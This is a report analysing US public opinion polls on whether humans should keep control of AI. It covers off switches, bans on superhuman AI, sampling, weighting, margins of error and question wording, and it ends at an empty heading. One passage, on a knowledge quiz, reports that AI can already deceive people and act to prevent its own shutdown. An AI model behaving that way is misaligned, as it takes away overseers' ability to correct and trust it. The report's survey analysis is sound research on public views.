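# What ordinary people believe about whether humans should stay in charge of AI

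## What are people being asked when they are asked about human control of AI?

Human control of AI means that people can direct, correct, overrule and shut down an AI system. Researchers have surveyed the public about AI for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Most of the research it reviews comes from North America and Europe, and the newer polls on human control are mostly American too. Human control has become a more practical question since companies began selling AI agents, which plan and carry out actions for a user, and announcing plans for superhuman AI (or superintelligence), which would outperform the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

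"Human control" can mean many things. In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under human control was a very or extremely important priority for the government (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Someone who gave that answer may have been thinking of a ban on superintelligence, a doctor checking a scan, a shutdown button or their own job.

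### Four questions that polls run together

One question is whether anyone should build superhuman AI before people can control it. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed that companies should hold off building AI that is "smarter than humans" until they have shown that they can control it. People who never want such a system to exist can agree with that, and so can people who are eager for it but want the safety work finished first. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave these two groups separate answers to choose from.

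Polls also differ in how they describe the AI being built. The AI Policy Institute described it to voters only as "smarter than humans". The Future of Life Institute first gave respondents a description of systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI.

Other questions concern delegation, which means letting an AI system take a decision or action that a person would otherwise take. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether they would be willing to work under an AI program as their direct supervisor, with the program assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. Delegation comes in degrees, which a poll can fail to distinguish. Quinnipiac also asked who should read medical scans if AI proved more accurate,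 and offered "a combination of both AI and a human" as one answer, which doesn't specify whose reading stands when the two disagree. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* distinguishes more clearly between letting AI make the final decision unsupervised, letting it only assist, and keeping it out of the decision.

Other survey questions concern the power to approve, overrule or shut down a system once it is running. The Future of Life Institute, in *AI Principles* (2026), asked likely voters whether people should have both the authority and the ability to "understand, guide, limit, and override" AI systems. These powers differ a good deal in practice, since approving every action takes constant work, while an off switch is needed only when something goes wrong. The AI Policy Institute asked about a "guaranteed" off switch, but its write-up,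 *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism. It could mean cutting off specialised chips, revoking access to the model, or shutting down a data centre.

Finally, some questions are about whether AI should be allowed to replace people. The Future of Life Institute asked people whether they agreed that AI "should not supplant the foundational relationships that give life meaning", such as family and friendship. Replacement can also mean losing a job or, in the most extreme case, succession, in which AI takes humanity's place as the dominant or only intelligent life. Not every question about replacement is about whether it is acceptable. CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies are trying to replace human workers. Answering yes expresses a belief about the companies, which people can hold whether they welcome the prospect or dread it.

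Dana, an invented respondent, works nights as a dispatcher for a freight company. She agrees that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. She would also happily work for an AI supervisor, because her present manager forgets to post the rota and she doubts software would be worse. She insists that someone at the firm must be able to overrule the software and switch it off. She would accept AI taking over dispatching altogether if she got a decent payout, but she would hate to see a chatbot replace her mother's friends.

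Dana's answers are consistent. She will let AI make decisions as long as people can take back control, and she cares more about some kinds of replacement than others. But a pollster could count her as cautious about AI after asking only about the off switch, or as enthusiastic after asking only about the supervisor.

Some polls ask about human control as part of a package of policies. One Future of Life Institute question had people choose between two packages. The first combined the statement that AI should "serve people, not replace them" with human control, limits on concentrated power, protection of children, privacy rights and corporate accountability. The second offered fast development and light rules. The answers show which package people preferred, but very little about which parts of it mattered to them.

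### How pollsters choose people and question them

In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of being invited. Quinnipiac draws one by dialling random landline and mobile numbers. AP-NORC uses a standing panel whose members NORC selected at random, and interviews them online or by telephone. Nobody can volunteer for either poll, though many of those invited decline.

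An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. The AI Policy Institute found its 1,007 likely voters in two days through Cint Exchange, which supplies such panels. Rutgers used another supplier and set quotas so that its sample would have the right shares of men and women, age groups and so on. Opt-in polls are fast and cheap, but people who join survey panels may differ from people who don't.

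A poll's description does not always make clear whether it sampled the public at random or relied on volunteers. Bryson Gillette, which interviewed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in 2025, reached them by text message and through a panel and described them all as "randomly selected". That phrase could also describe people drawn at random from a list of volunteers, who are not a random sample of the public.

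Whatever the sample, pollsters then weight it by counting some answers more heavily than others so that the total resembles the population. Suppose graduates make up 60 of 100 respondents but only 40% of the population. Each graduate's answer then counts as two-thirds of an answer, and everyone else's as one and a half. AP-NORC (2026) weighted its July 2026 poll by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote.

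Pollsters may also flag careless respondents. The Future of Life Institute says in *New Poll* (2026) that its attention checks included questions about fictional politicians and policies.

Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. If panel members are more at ease with technology than other people of the same age, schooling and vote, weighting on those three traits will not correct for it. Rutgers included internet use among its weights, but the AI Policy Institute did not. The institute points to a 2023 check in which the polling company YouGov repeated a set of the institute's questions and got similar results. That offers some reassurance about the supplier, but it is weaker evidence for the method because YouGov's respondents also sign up to take surveys.

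The form of the question matters as well. Agreeing with a single statement costs a respondent nothing. A forced choice makes people pick between stated alternatives, so it measures preference against a particular rival. The AI Policy Institute offered three policies in pairs: no regulation, mandatory safeguards, and a temporary ban on more powerful systems. Support for the ban in such a design depends on what stands beside it. (The choices were not entirely forced, since "not sure" was available.)

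Other methods give people arguments or information before asking their opinion. Researchers at the University of Maryland showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before asking whether they supported it, and majorities found the arguments on both sides convincing. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing material, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. The final survey is used to estimate what the public would think if it had looked into the matter.

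A citizens' assembly is a small group chosen by lot that learns about an issue, deliberates and writes recommendations with reasons. It would be a poor way to measure public opinion, because even a perfectly random group of 100 people has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points.

### What the margin of error measures

Two random samples from the same population will give slightly different answers by chance. The margin of error describes how far chance is likely to move a sample's result from the figure a survey of everyone would give. At the usual 95% level, about 95 in 100 samples would land within that margin.

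For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the margin depends on the number of respondents. It is widest when opinion splits evenly. For 1,007 people that gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,007) ≈ 0.031, or ±3.1 points.

The AI Policy Institute interviewed 1,007 people and reports ±4.2. Running the formula backwards shows how many respondents a simple random sample would need for a margin that wide:

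0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.042)² ≈ 544.

So the weighting has cut the effective sample to about 54% of the interviews, because unequal weights make the result depend more on fewer people. A standard way to approximate the effective sample size is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of their squares. In the example with too many graduates, 100 interviews give an effective sample of about 86.

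The design effect is the ratio of a poll's actual sample size to its effective sample size, and some pollsters publish it. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre's survey of people who use AI language models, reports a design effect of 1.33 for a group of 261 respondents, which widens the margin of error from 6.1 points to 7.0. The AI Policy Institute's figures imply a design effect of about 1.85.

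Some polls report the margin of error for a simple random sample even when their data were weighted or collected online. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults reports ±2.2 percentage points, although Bryson Gillette weighted the data. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports ±3.1 points for an online poll of 1,000 voters. In contrast, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the survey company Verasight, reports a wider margin than the simple formula gives.

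| Poll | Respondents | Reported margin | Simple random sample | Effective sample implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | about 1,140 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 | ±3.3 | ±2.6 | about 880 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 | ±2.8 | ±2.4 | about 1,220 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | about 540 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | ±4.7 | ±3.1 | about 430 |
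| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | no allowance made |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±3.1 | no allowance made |

A narrow margin of error can mean that the pollster didn't account for the precision lost to weighting. If weighting reduced the 2025 survey's precision as much as it reduced that of the AI Policy Institute's poll, the 2025 margin would be about ±3.0 percentage points.

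Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. AP-NORC (2026) reports a margin of error of ±3.7 percentage points for all adults in its July 2026 poll, but ±6.0 for Republicans and ±5.4 for Democrats. A gap between the parties therefore has to reach about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation in drawing a random sample. It leaves out errors that arise when people whom no panel reaches, or who refuse to take part, differ from respondents in ways the weights miss. It also leaves out the effects of slanted wording and of respondents taking "off switch" to mean different things. It doesn't account for the gap between saying you would refuse an AI boss and turning down the job, or for changes in opinion between the interviews and the day someone quotes them. Opt-in panels aren't drawn at random from the population, so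 their margin holds only if the weighted volunteers behave as a random sample would.

### Who pays for the polls

Universities pay for some of this research, often with outside funding. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) credits the university and three other funders, including the John Templeton Foundation. News organisations such as CBS News commission polls because they can report the results as news. Advocacy groups commission them to influence policy, and companies to advertise their services or serve clients.

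The organisation that funds a survey may not be the one that conducts it. USAFacts funded *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), which AP-NORC conducted. The AI Policy Institute, by contrast, designed its own questionnaire and bought access to respondents.

A sponsor with a cause can run an honest survey, but it usually chooses the subject, often has a say in the wording, and may decide whether to publish the results. In *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls, AI Impacts calls the AI Policy Institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warns that some other groups may decide whether to publish based on what they found. Polls can also be used to prepare a campaign. Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI dangers and proposed rules, including a requirement for a company "kill switch", to learn which messages worked.

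The Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll tested principles from a declaration the institute had endorsed, and the institute called the results a "clear mandate for policymakers". The title of its 2025 survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, groups people who want rules with people who want a ban.

Readers can best judge a poll by reading its full questionnaire, and both groups publish theirs. The AI Policy Institute describes its practice as "neutral ordering, balanced framing, and no advocacy-push items", and many of its questions do set out arguments from supporters and critics. But it also asked voters to agree or disagree with a single statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. A voter who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it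 could not express both views.

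## Do people want powerful AI kept under human control?

Most people in the United States want powerful AI kept under human control. News organisations, universities and advocacy groups have all found large majorities in favour. Their results vary more on how far people would go to keep control and on who feels most strongly about it.

Eight in ten Americans want the government to give human control a high priority, according to an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. About as many called protecting American workers extremely or very important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press story on the poll (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reports that only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. At least three in ten adults must therefore have rated human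 control that highly and innovation lower. The high figure for human control is easier to believe because many people clearly weren't calling every goal important.

The AI Policy Institute's questions were more specific. On 10 and 11 June 2026 the institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed with these statements:

- "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." 86% agreed and 6% disagreed.
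- AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control of them. 82% agreed and 8% disagreed.
- There is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems as they grow more powerful, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed. 84% agreed and 7% disagreed.

None of the three questions included an argument against the proposal. A question that did suggests how much weaker support might be for a particular measure. The institute asked about working with other countries on safety standards, and gave a case for it (which mentioned "loss of human control") and a case against it (which mentioned China). Support was 55%, with 26% opposed. That is a different proposal, so the gap in support doesn't measure the effect of the arguments. But it would be rash to expect 86% support for an actual off-switch law once its opponents had started campaigning.

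### Slowing down, stopping and waiting for proof

The Future of Life Institute got a lower figure by offering more answers. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, its pollster asked 2,000 adults how companies should develop superhuman AI, if at all. Of these, 64% wanted nobody to build it ever, or at least not until it is proven safe and controllable. About 30% of all respondents said never, which leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once they had the proof. Another 16% accepted development under current conditions, including 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

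The same people also answered for "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform about as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Here 17% said never and 40% wanted proof first. So opposition to building the technology at all was much weaker for AI that merely equals human experts, while the demand for proof was, if anything, a little stronger. (The write-up is careless about the people at the other end. Its summary puts those happy for expert-level AI to go ahead at just under one in ten, and its detailed results put them at 17%.)

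Other pollsters asked how fast AI should be developed. In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, 47% of adults said American AI companies should slow down, the most popular of four options. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer mandatory safeguards to a temporary ban when they have to choose.

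The 30% who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll chose a halt that could end. Their view is closer to that of the Future of Life Institute survey's wait-for-proof group than to that of the 30% in that survey who said never, so the two 30% figures measure different opinions.

These answers reflect a general feeling that AI is moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said so, and only 8% said it was moving too slowly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters said the same about the use of AI, and in May YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast.

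Quinnipiac University found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 77% of the same sample wanted AI development to slow down or stop anyway. Slower development isn't a drawback for them, so their support doesn't show that they would give up something they value for safety. A harder test would be whether people would still support the standards if meeting them delayed something people want, such as new medicines.

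Most Americans worry about losing control of AI, but these polls suggest that other risks worry them more. Quinnipiac found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and CBS found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing so. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, reports that voters lean towards economic disruption when asked to weigh it against AI falling out of human control. An off switch wouldn't settle either of those worries. For example, a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital already has control of the system.

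### What has changed since 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018, several years before most Americans had used a chatbot. The survey was for the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group then at the University of Oxford. Respondents were almost evenly split on building machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human: 31% supported it, 27% opposed it, 29% did neither and 12% didn't know (chapter *High-level machine intelligence*). About a third (34%) expected such machines to do more harm than good, including 12% who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. But an overwhelming majority thought that AI and robots need careful management (chapter *General attitudes toward AI*).

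The 27% opposed in 2018 and the 64% who wanted to wait or never build in 2025 don't show that opposition has more than doubled, because the surveys asked different questions. The 2018 question described a less capable machine and had no answer for people who wanted proof of safety first. Those people could have chosen support, opposition or a middle answer. The closest thing to flat opposition in the 2025 survey is the 30% who said never, which is hardly different from 27%.

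Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it does rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then levelled off, and was 52% again in the results published in June 2026.

Quinnipiac has asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and was 53% in September 2026. The rise is too large to be chance, but the two-point drop could easily be. Gallup's repeated survey with Bentley University found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults (Gallup, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, however, reports that the share of voters who say AI worries them has fallen over three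 years to around four in ten. Americans are warier than in 2021, but the trend since 2023 depends on the survey question.

The most careful measurement of recent change comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed a probability panel in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Between the two waves, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant. The survey could detect a real shift, since opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months.

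Steady totals can hide changes in individual answers. Annenberg could check for these because it surveyed the same people twice. For AI's expected impact on the country, the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The two sets of answers were clearly related, but many people must have changed theirs, in directions that largely cancelled out.

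These repeated questions track related attitudes, but none of them mentions human control. The large majorities in favor of human control come mostly from questions asked only once, in the past year or so.

### Who wants control most

Party makes little difference to whether people want human control of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported the off switch. The party groups are small enough that this gap could be due to chance, and the gaps on the other two control statements are no larger. AP-NORC also found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans treat human control as a high priority.

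Democrats and Republicans differ on whether the current pace of AI development and the current rules are acceptable. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Annenberg found a gap of the same size on whether the government has done too little.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| There should be a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 83% |
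| Congress should ensure the risk of losing control is addressed (AI Policy Institute) | 87% | 82% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control (AI Policy Institute) | 84% | 83% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 58% |

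YouGov and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question four months apart and found party gaps of 5 and 22 points. Republicans may have moved towards the view of President Trump, who has argued against slowing AI down because China would gain. Or YouGov's volunteers may differ from NORC's randomly chosen panel. Annenberg had already found a 24-point gap on regulation in the spring, which is slight evidence against a recent Republican shift, though it asked a different question.

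Partisan views of AI can change quickly. Rutgers University found that in late 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Even so, majorities of both parties wanted AI strictly regulated (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans).

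Women are more cautious than men in almost every poll that reports the difference. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66% of the people who were content for superhuman AI to go ahead were men. Men were also more supportive of developing advanced AI in the 2018 survey, and Zhang and Dafoe pointed out that this contradicts the claim, made by the psychologist Steven Pinker among others, that it is mainly men who fear advanced AI.

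Polls disagree about whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, concern rises from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and over. The youngest group is also less supportive of the off switch, though 74% still want one. Fox News found over-65s more likely than under-30s to say AI use is moving too fast. But Ortutay and Sanders report the opposite from AP-NORC, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60, and Annenberg found that 47% of adults under 30 expect AI's impact on the country to be negative, against 30% of those 65 and over.

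Sampling noise can't explain all of these gaps, which are large and run in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the AI Policy Institute used an opt-in panel, whose younger members may be unusually comfortable with technology. Another is that the institute and Fox polled voters, while AP-NORC and Annenberg polled all adults, and young people who don't vote may feel worse about AI than those who do. The questions also differed, and an older person can worry about AI but still expect it to be good for the country on balance. The two probability panels are more trustworthy for adults as a whole, and they suggest that young people are more pessimistic about AI than older people.

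Heavy AI users are more hopeful about AI than non-users, but nearly as likely to want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. On regulation, 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users are worried about AI.

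The Future of Life Institute found that 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, far more than in most groups. But slow, heavily regulated development was the approach these workers supported most. Since both had majority support, some workers must have supported both.

The institute also reports that people who know more about AI want more caution. It tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI withheld until proven safe, or forever, compared with 49% of low scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who believes those two things has a reason to want stronger controls, however little else they know, so part of the link comes from the choice of questions. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way,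 and made up 36% of those content to let superhuman AI go ahead. A quiz on how developers train AI systems would be a fairer test of whether understanding AI makes people more cautious.

### Wanting control and expecting to keep it

The majorities above concern what people think should happen, which differs from what they expect to happen. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and only 23% expected government or the limits of the technology to prevent it. About half thought it would arrive within five years.

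Since 64% of adults wanted superhuman AI withheld until it is proven safe, or forever, and 67% expected it to be built, at least 31% must hold both views. Some of them may expect it to be proven safe first, so holding both views isn't necessarily pessimistic. But around half of the sample thought companies would develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", which suggests that many people don't expect to get what they want.

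Americans also have little faith in the people who would have to keep AI under control. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who have none. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, the most common answer, at 39%, was that neither could be trusted to do a good job. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his interstate around the clock. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

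Eight in ten voters want AI under human control, but many of them would not believe a promise from a company or an agency to keep it there. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and the companies building the technology fourth.

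## How far do the answers depend on the wording?

Support for a ban on more powerful AI can triple when a pollster changes the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between three policies, two at a time:

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% | 13% |
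| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |

The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proved they would be safe. Mandatory standards would require companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including AI "evading human control". With no regulation, AI users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity, and AI makers would face no new rules.

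Suppose Dana, the freight dispatcher, prefers mandatory standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. She picks the ban when the alternative is no regulation and rejects it when the alternative is standards, though her preferences are the same in both cases. Many voters seem to share her ranking. At least 42% (63 minus 21) would choose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. When the alternative changed from no regulation to standards, support for the ban fell by 47 points among Democrats and 38 among Republicans.

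A campaigner and an AI company could both truthfully report how many voters chose a ban, with the campaigner citing 63% and the company 21%. The 21% is a better guide to how many people want a ban for its own sake, because the 63% mostly measures dislike of leaving AI unregulated. But the question that produced the 21% described the standards as if they would work, so voters who doubted that any company could stop an AI system from evading control had no way to say so. Some of them might have chosen the ban if the question had raised that doubt.

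Among voters, 82% agreed that companies should demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human AI, and 66% preferred standards to a ban, so at least 48% (82 plus 66, minus 100) must have done both. They may not be contradicting themselves. Today's systems could improve a good deal before a voter considered them smarter than humans, and the ban would stop that improvement immediately. So the 82% shouldn't be read as a demand to halt development now.

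Local data centres produced the same pattern. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred to allow no new ones in their community. When the alternative came with guardrails, 38% did. (The guardrails included help for displaced workers, so this wasn't purely a choice about safety.)

### Eight ways of asking about oversight

The AI Policy Institute also compared eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest when the only alternative to mandatory standards was no regulation. When the alternative was milder, such as voluntary testing or standards set by the companies themselves, between 62% and 69% chose oversight. Three other questions each presented a single proposal with arguments for and against it, and support was 59%, 65% and 71%.

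The institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the three pairings in the table above describe the policies without giving arguments against any of them.

The 19-point range also mixes differences in wording with differences in policy. The 59% was for national-security testing that the government had been arranging with AI companies, and the 71% was for a bill that would require companies to run safety tests. The closest thing to a clean comparison is between two questions about roughly the same policy, a formal safety review before release, and there the change in format made little difference. When the alternative was light-touch oversight, 68% chose the review, and when the institute asked about the review alone, with arguments on both sides, 65% supported it.

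Opposition to oversight was at most 24% on each of the eight questions. But the same organisation wrote all of them, and a pollster hostile to regulation might have found wording that drew more opposition.

### Could the control results be an illusion?

The highest figures for human control come from agree-or-disagree questions, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked one group of Americans whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 60% agreed. They asked a matched group whether social conditions are more to blame, and 57% agreed. The two figures add up to 117%, so about 17% would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

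If the same share of the AI Policy Institute's voters agreed out of habit but actually opposed an off switch, support would fall from 86% to 69% and opposition would rise from 6% to 23%. This estimate is rough because the habit may be stronger on an unfamiliar subject and weaker when people can answer "not sure", as these voters could. But support would fall below half only if habit accounted for more than 36 points, over twice what Schuman and Presser found.

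People may also invent an opinion on the spot. The political scientist Philip Converse described this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Many people gave different answers in different years. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have been less alike after four years than after two, but they were about equally alike. Converse concluded that a small group had firm views and that everyone else was answering more or less at random. He called these answers "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions can produce the same instability in people who do have views. A question about an "off switch" that doesn't specify a mechanism could easily have this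 effect.

Random answers can't produce a large majority, because they pull results towards an even split. If some voters had tossed a coin between "agree" and "disagree" on the off switch, about half of them would have disagreed. Only 6% of voters disagreed, so at most about 12% could have answered at random. Invented opinions are a bigger problem when combined with the habit of agreeing, because people with no view may then lean towards "agree".

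Two other findings suggest that Americans have real attitudes to AI. In the Annenberg surveys, people's answers about AI's effect on the country were clearly related to the answers they had given four months earlier. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the consultancy Slingshot Strategies, reports widespread concern among 1,087 adults who spoke their answers to open questions, with no list of answers to suggest it. Neither finding shows that people hold settled views on how to keep AI under control, however, because someone can feel uneasy about AI for years without thinking about an off switch until a pollster mentions it.

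Questions that leave out the case against a proposal can also inflate support. The best evidence comes from 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov described the proposal in three ways, one of which included a short statement of the opposing view. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, and was 60% in the version with the opposing view. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, tried to be more neutral. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one YouGov version gave the number as more than 1,000. They also added that other leaders disagreed. In their survey, 51% supported the pause and 25% opposed it.

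The University of Maryland likewise found that hearing objections doesn't necessarily change people's conclusions. Its 1,202 respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five domestic AI rules they considered. So a brief counterargument seems to reduce support for a proposal by zero to ten points. A ten-point drop would leave most of the majorities for human control intact, but it would erase a 51% majority for a pause.

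### Descriptions of AI

Pollsters also influence answers by how they describe AI. In early 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Elsey and Moss found that 48% did. They suggest that Monmouth's description may have made people think of hostile machines, but their own survey also offered more answer choices and drew its sample from a different source.

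The sample may matter a lot. When asked in very similar words whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 55% of Monmouth's respondents were in favour, compared with 70% of Elsey and Moss's. Since the two polls differed by 15 points on nearly the same question, wording probably doesn't explain all of the 39-point gap on a different one.

Experiments are better at isolating the effect of a description, because researchers randomly assign who reads which version. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms makes people more afraid of losing control of it. They recruited American adults with no computing background through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

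Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things like films and products. One version of the text on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The other version replaced that phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about losing control.

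Averaged over both technologies, the human-like language made a difference of about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The results were about seven times as likely if the language had no effect as if it had a meaningful one. For language models alone, the difference was 0.12 points towards more fear, but the evidence was inconclusive. A small effect is therefore still possible for the kind of AI most people now have in mind.

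The technology people read about made a bigger difference. Agreement that humans might lose control fell in every group after reading, but that drop means little because the later questionnaire used more extreme statements. The groups can still be compared, because they all answered the same questions. Average agreement fell by about 0.72 points among people who read about recommendation systems and about 0.35 among those who read about language models. The difference between these drops is roughly ten times the effect of the human-like language. Someone who thinks of Netflix when a pollster mentions AI may well give a less worried answer than someone who thinks of a chatbot.

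Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles warning of catastrophe. The articles lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points and reduced their confidence in safety testing. So a single reading session can change some views of AI, even though human-like language made hardly any difference.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described an imaginary assistant called Corion to 2,702 American adults in four experiments. Three of the experiments varied how autonomous it was. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on, change its own goals and act independently of others, while in the other version it could do none of this. In the first experiment, the 254 participants noticed the difference, rating Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 in the autonomous version and 12 in the other.

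Reading about the autonomous Corion made people see AI in general as somewhat more harmful. In the first experiment, the difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which would put the average reader of the autonomous version at about the 61st percentile of the other group. The effect shrank as the experiments got bigger. In the last one, with 1,451 participants, it works out to about 0.11 standard deviations, or the 54th percentile.

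Describing Corion as autonomous had no significant effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments. Describing it as able to feel raised support in one, lowered it in another and had no effect in the third, so Pauketat and colleagues found no consistent effect. However, an assistant that switches itself on to read about the wind poses little threat to human control, and the questions covered bans on things such as "AI-enhanced humans", which are very different from superintelligence. Still, the two versions of Corion differed greatly, and support for bans changed little. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, by contrast, changing the alternative offered to respondents shifted support by 42 points.

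Other details of a question can matter more than the description. YouGov asked in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. When Elsey and Moss limited the question to the next 50 years, 22% thought it at least moderately likely, and for the next ten years only 9% did. The two surveys used different answer scales, so the time limit may not explain the whole drop from 44% to 22%. But the 22% and 9% figures come from the same people using the same scale.

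### Agreeing with something and caring about it

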